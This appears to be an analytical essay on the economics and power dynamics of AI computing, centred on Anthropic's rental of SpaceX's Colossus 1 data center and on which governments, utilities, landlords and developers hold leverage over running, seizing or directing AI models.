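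Colossus 1 had more than 220,000 of the rented chips and drew more than 300 MW. If the other 105,000 were newer chips that need about 2 kW each, the whole rental covered roughly 510 MW. On that assumption, Anthropic was paying about $29 billion per gigawatt per year. Microsoft's five-year contract with Nebius in New Jersey comes to $11.6 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, Anthropic would have paid about $6 billion a year.

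The price looks less extraordinary when compared with short-term rents. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. If each of the newer chips equals 2.5 H100s, Anthropic was paying about $3 per hour for each H100-equivalent. Newkirk and colleagues use a rate of $2.40, which comes to $3.12 after adding the 30% rise in rents in 2026. Anthropic seems to have paid roughly the going rate for a very large number of chips it could use immediately. Microsoft got a much lower price by committing for five years to a site that Nebius still had to finish.

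The difference of about $9 billion a year reflects the rise in rents and Anthropic's right to leave early, as well as the value of electricity. But most of the value comes from having chips, a building and power in one place at the right time. Even if all the electricity cost 30 cents per kWh, the bill for 510 MW would be only $1.3 billion, or 9% of the rent. SpaceX collects the rest and pays for the chips and buildings out of it. Local governments around Memphis gave the permissions that made the campus possible, but they have no automatic claim to more money when the rent rises.

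Anthropic's rent went up, but the increase pays for an undisclosed amount of additional computing. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December. That is nearly two and a half times the rate agreed in May.

Either SpaceX or Anthropic can give 90 days' notice to end one of their agreements from January 2027 and the other from March. SpaceX could use this to demand more rent. Anthropic has arranged $213.8 billion of computing that depends on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals, or that could still be cancelled. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this to arrive by the end of September 2027. Anthropic also has firm commitments from Amazon,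 Google and others, but replacing $3.1 billion of computing a month by the spring would be very hard.

SpaceX would also take a risk by giving notice. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion. SpaceX told American securities regulators in June that it could easily find other tenants "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity". It had an incentive to say so, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic enough to have to publish the contracts. The claim was plausible in June, when the deal was worth $1.25 billion a month, but few companies could pay $3.1 billion a month, especially after the autumn's fall in AI shares.

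### Stopping AI and directing it

A government or utility that can switch off a data center can stop the models running there. To direct them, it would have to decide what they learn, which requests they refuse and who may use them. That requires three things an American county or utility doesn't have: the models' weights, software to run them efficiently on the site's chips, and people who know how to change a model without ruining it.

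Even a company with its own model may find it hard to use a given data center well. SpaceX has chips, power, AI engineers and a model, Grok. But according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, the company had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of delays between the sites and mismatched chips. It rented the site to Anthropic, which could use it.

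In principle, a host could threaten to cut off a site unless the developer changed its models. The threat works only if losing the site would hurt the developer more than complying. If the site provides 2% of the developer's computing, the developer can move its most valuable work elsewhere and give up the least valuable 2%, so it probably wouldn't change a worldwide product to keep the site. If the site provides 30%, the developer might agree to major changes.

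The host would also need to know whether the developer had kept its promise. It has a fair chance of enforcing rules about local content or data, because it can easily check how a chatbot answers users in its own country. It would be harder to check how the developer trained a model in another country or tested it for dangerous abilities. Staff at a data center can measure its power draw, but they can't tell from the reading which model is running.

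### Seizure, emergencies and landlords with their own models

There is a good case that hosts and infrastructure owners nevertheless have more bargaining power than developers. Nobody can direct a model that isn't running. In a serious conflict, a government may not care that idle chips cost their owner $7 billion per gigawatt each year. It could send soldiers to the site, detain the staff and demand the keys to the software. A country with a capable AI company, such as the UAE with G42, might then be able to run the seized models.

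Google could stop renting chips to Anthropic and use them for Gemini without seizing anything, because it has its own weights, software and researchers. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns of this risk in its prospectus. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's computing, compete with it and own part of it. They could put their own computing needs first, and they may also learn about Anthropic's business from the computing it orders. Developers have no comparable leverage over these suppliers, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

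Developers' home governments also have emergency powers. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. A president facing a war or a major cyberattack would probably go much further.

The case for bargaining power is weakest for foreign hosts, because seizing a data center doesn't let a government decide what the developer does next. The government gets one copy of a model, and the developer can keep serving everyone else from other sites. The developer would also stop sending improved versions, and the United States could withhold new chips. If the developer had encrypted the weights and kept the keys abroad, the government might get only the hardware. Seizure is still a serious security risk, because even an old copy could be very useful for cyberattacks or weapons research.

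Landlords like Google have a stronger position, but if Google used it, it would lose rent and reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic also has software that moves work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips at several cloud companies, so no single landlord can stop all its work. Anthropic is now leasing data centers more directly, from partners who find the land and power, and will owe them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. These leases make it less dependent on competitors but add to what it must pay even if its customers leave.

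A chip owner may also earn more from a rival's model than from its own. Elon Musk has warned that renting out computing might be more profitable for SpaceX than developing new AI, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). As long as customers pay more for Claude than for Grok, Anthropic can outbid SpaceX's own researchers for SpaceX's chips. A developer's best protection against the companies it rents from is a model that earns more per chip than theirs, and it would lose that protection if their models caught up.

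The American government has the strongest claim to leverage over AI developers, because it can reach their offices, staff and bank accounts as well as their data centers. Its powers have limits. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. But Congress could give a president similar authority over AI. These powers come from the government's jurisdiction over the companies and would be just as strong if electricity were plentiful.

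### Who leads in each kind of leverage

Each row below has its own ranking, because the companies that can charge the highest prices often can't stop a running site, and the power to stop a site often doesn't include control over its models. The rankings are judgments based on conditions in late 2026.

| Kind of leverage | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a higher price | Chip and memory makers | Owners of chips that already have power | Owners of existing power plants |
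| Delaying or refusing new sites | US government, through chip licenses abroad | State and local governments | Utilities and grid operators |
| Stopping a running site | National governments | Infrastructure owners | Utilities, mainly in emergencies |
| Directing models | Developers | Developers' home governments | Infrastructure owners with their own models |

Chip licenses come first in the second row because denying them can leave every new site in a country without chips, while a county can stop only the sites within its borders. Sites in the United States don't need these licenses, so state and local governments have the most influence over them.

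Utilities rank low even though many developers are waiting for them, because regulators limit what they can charge and whom they can refuse.

Developers lead only in the last row, but the largest also have leverage as customers, because they are hard to replace and can make owners compete for their business. A smaller developer with a weaker model has neither advantage and must accept the owner's terms.
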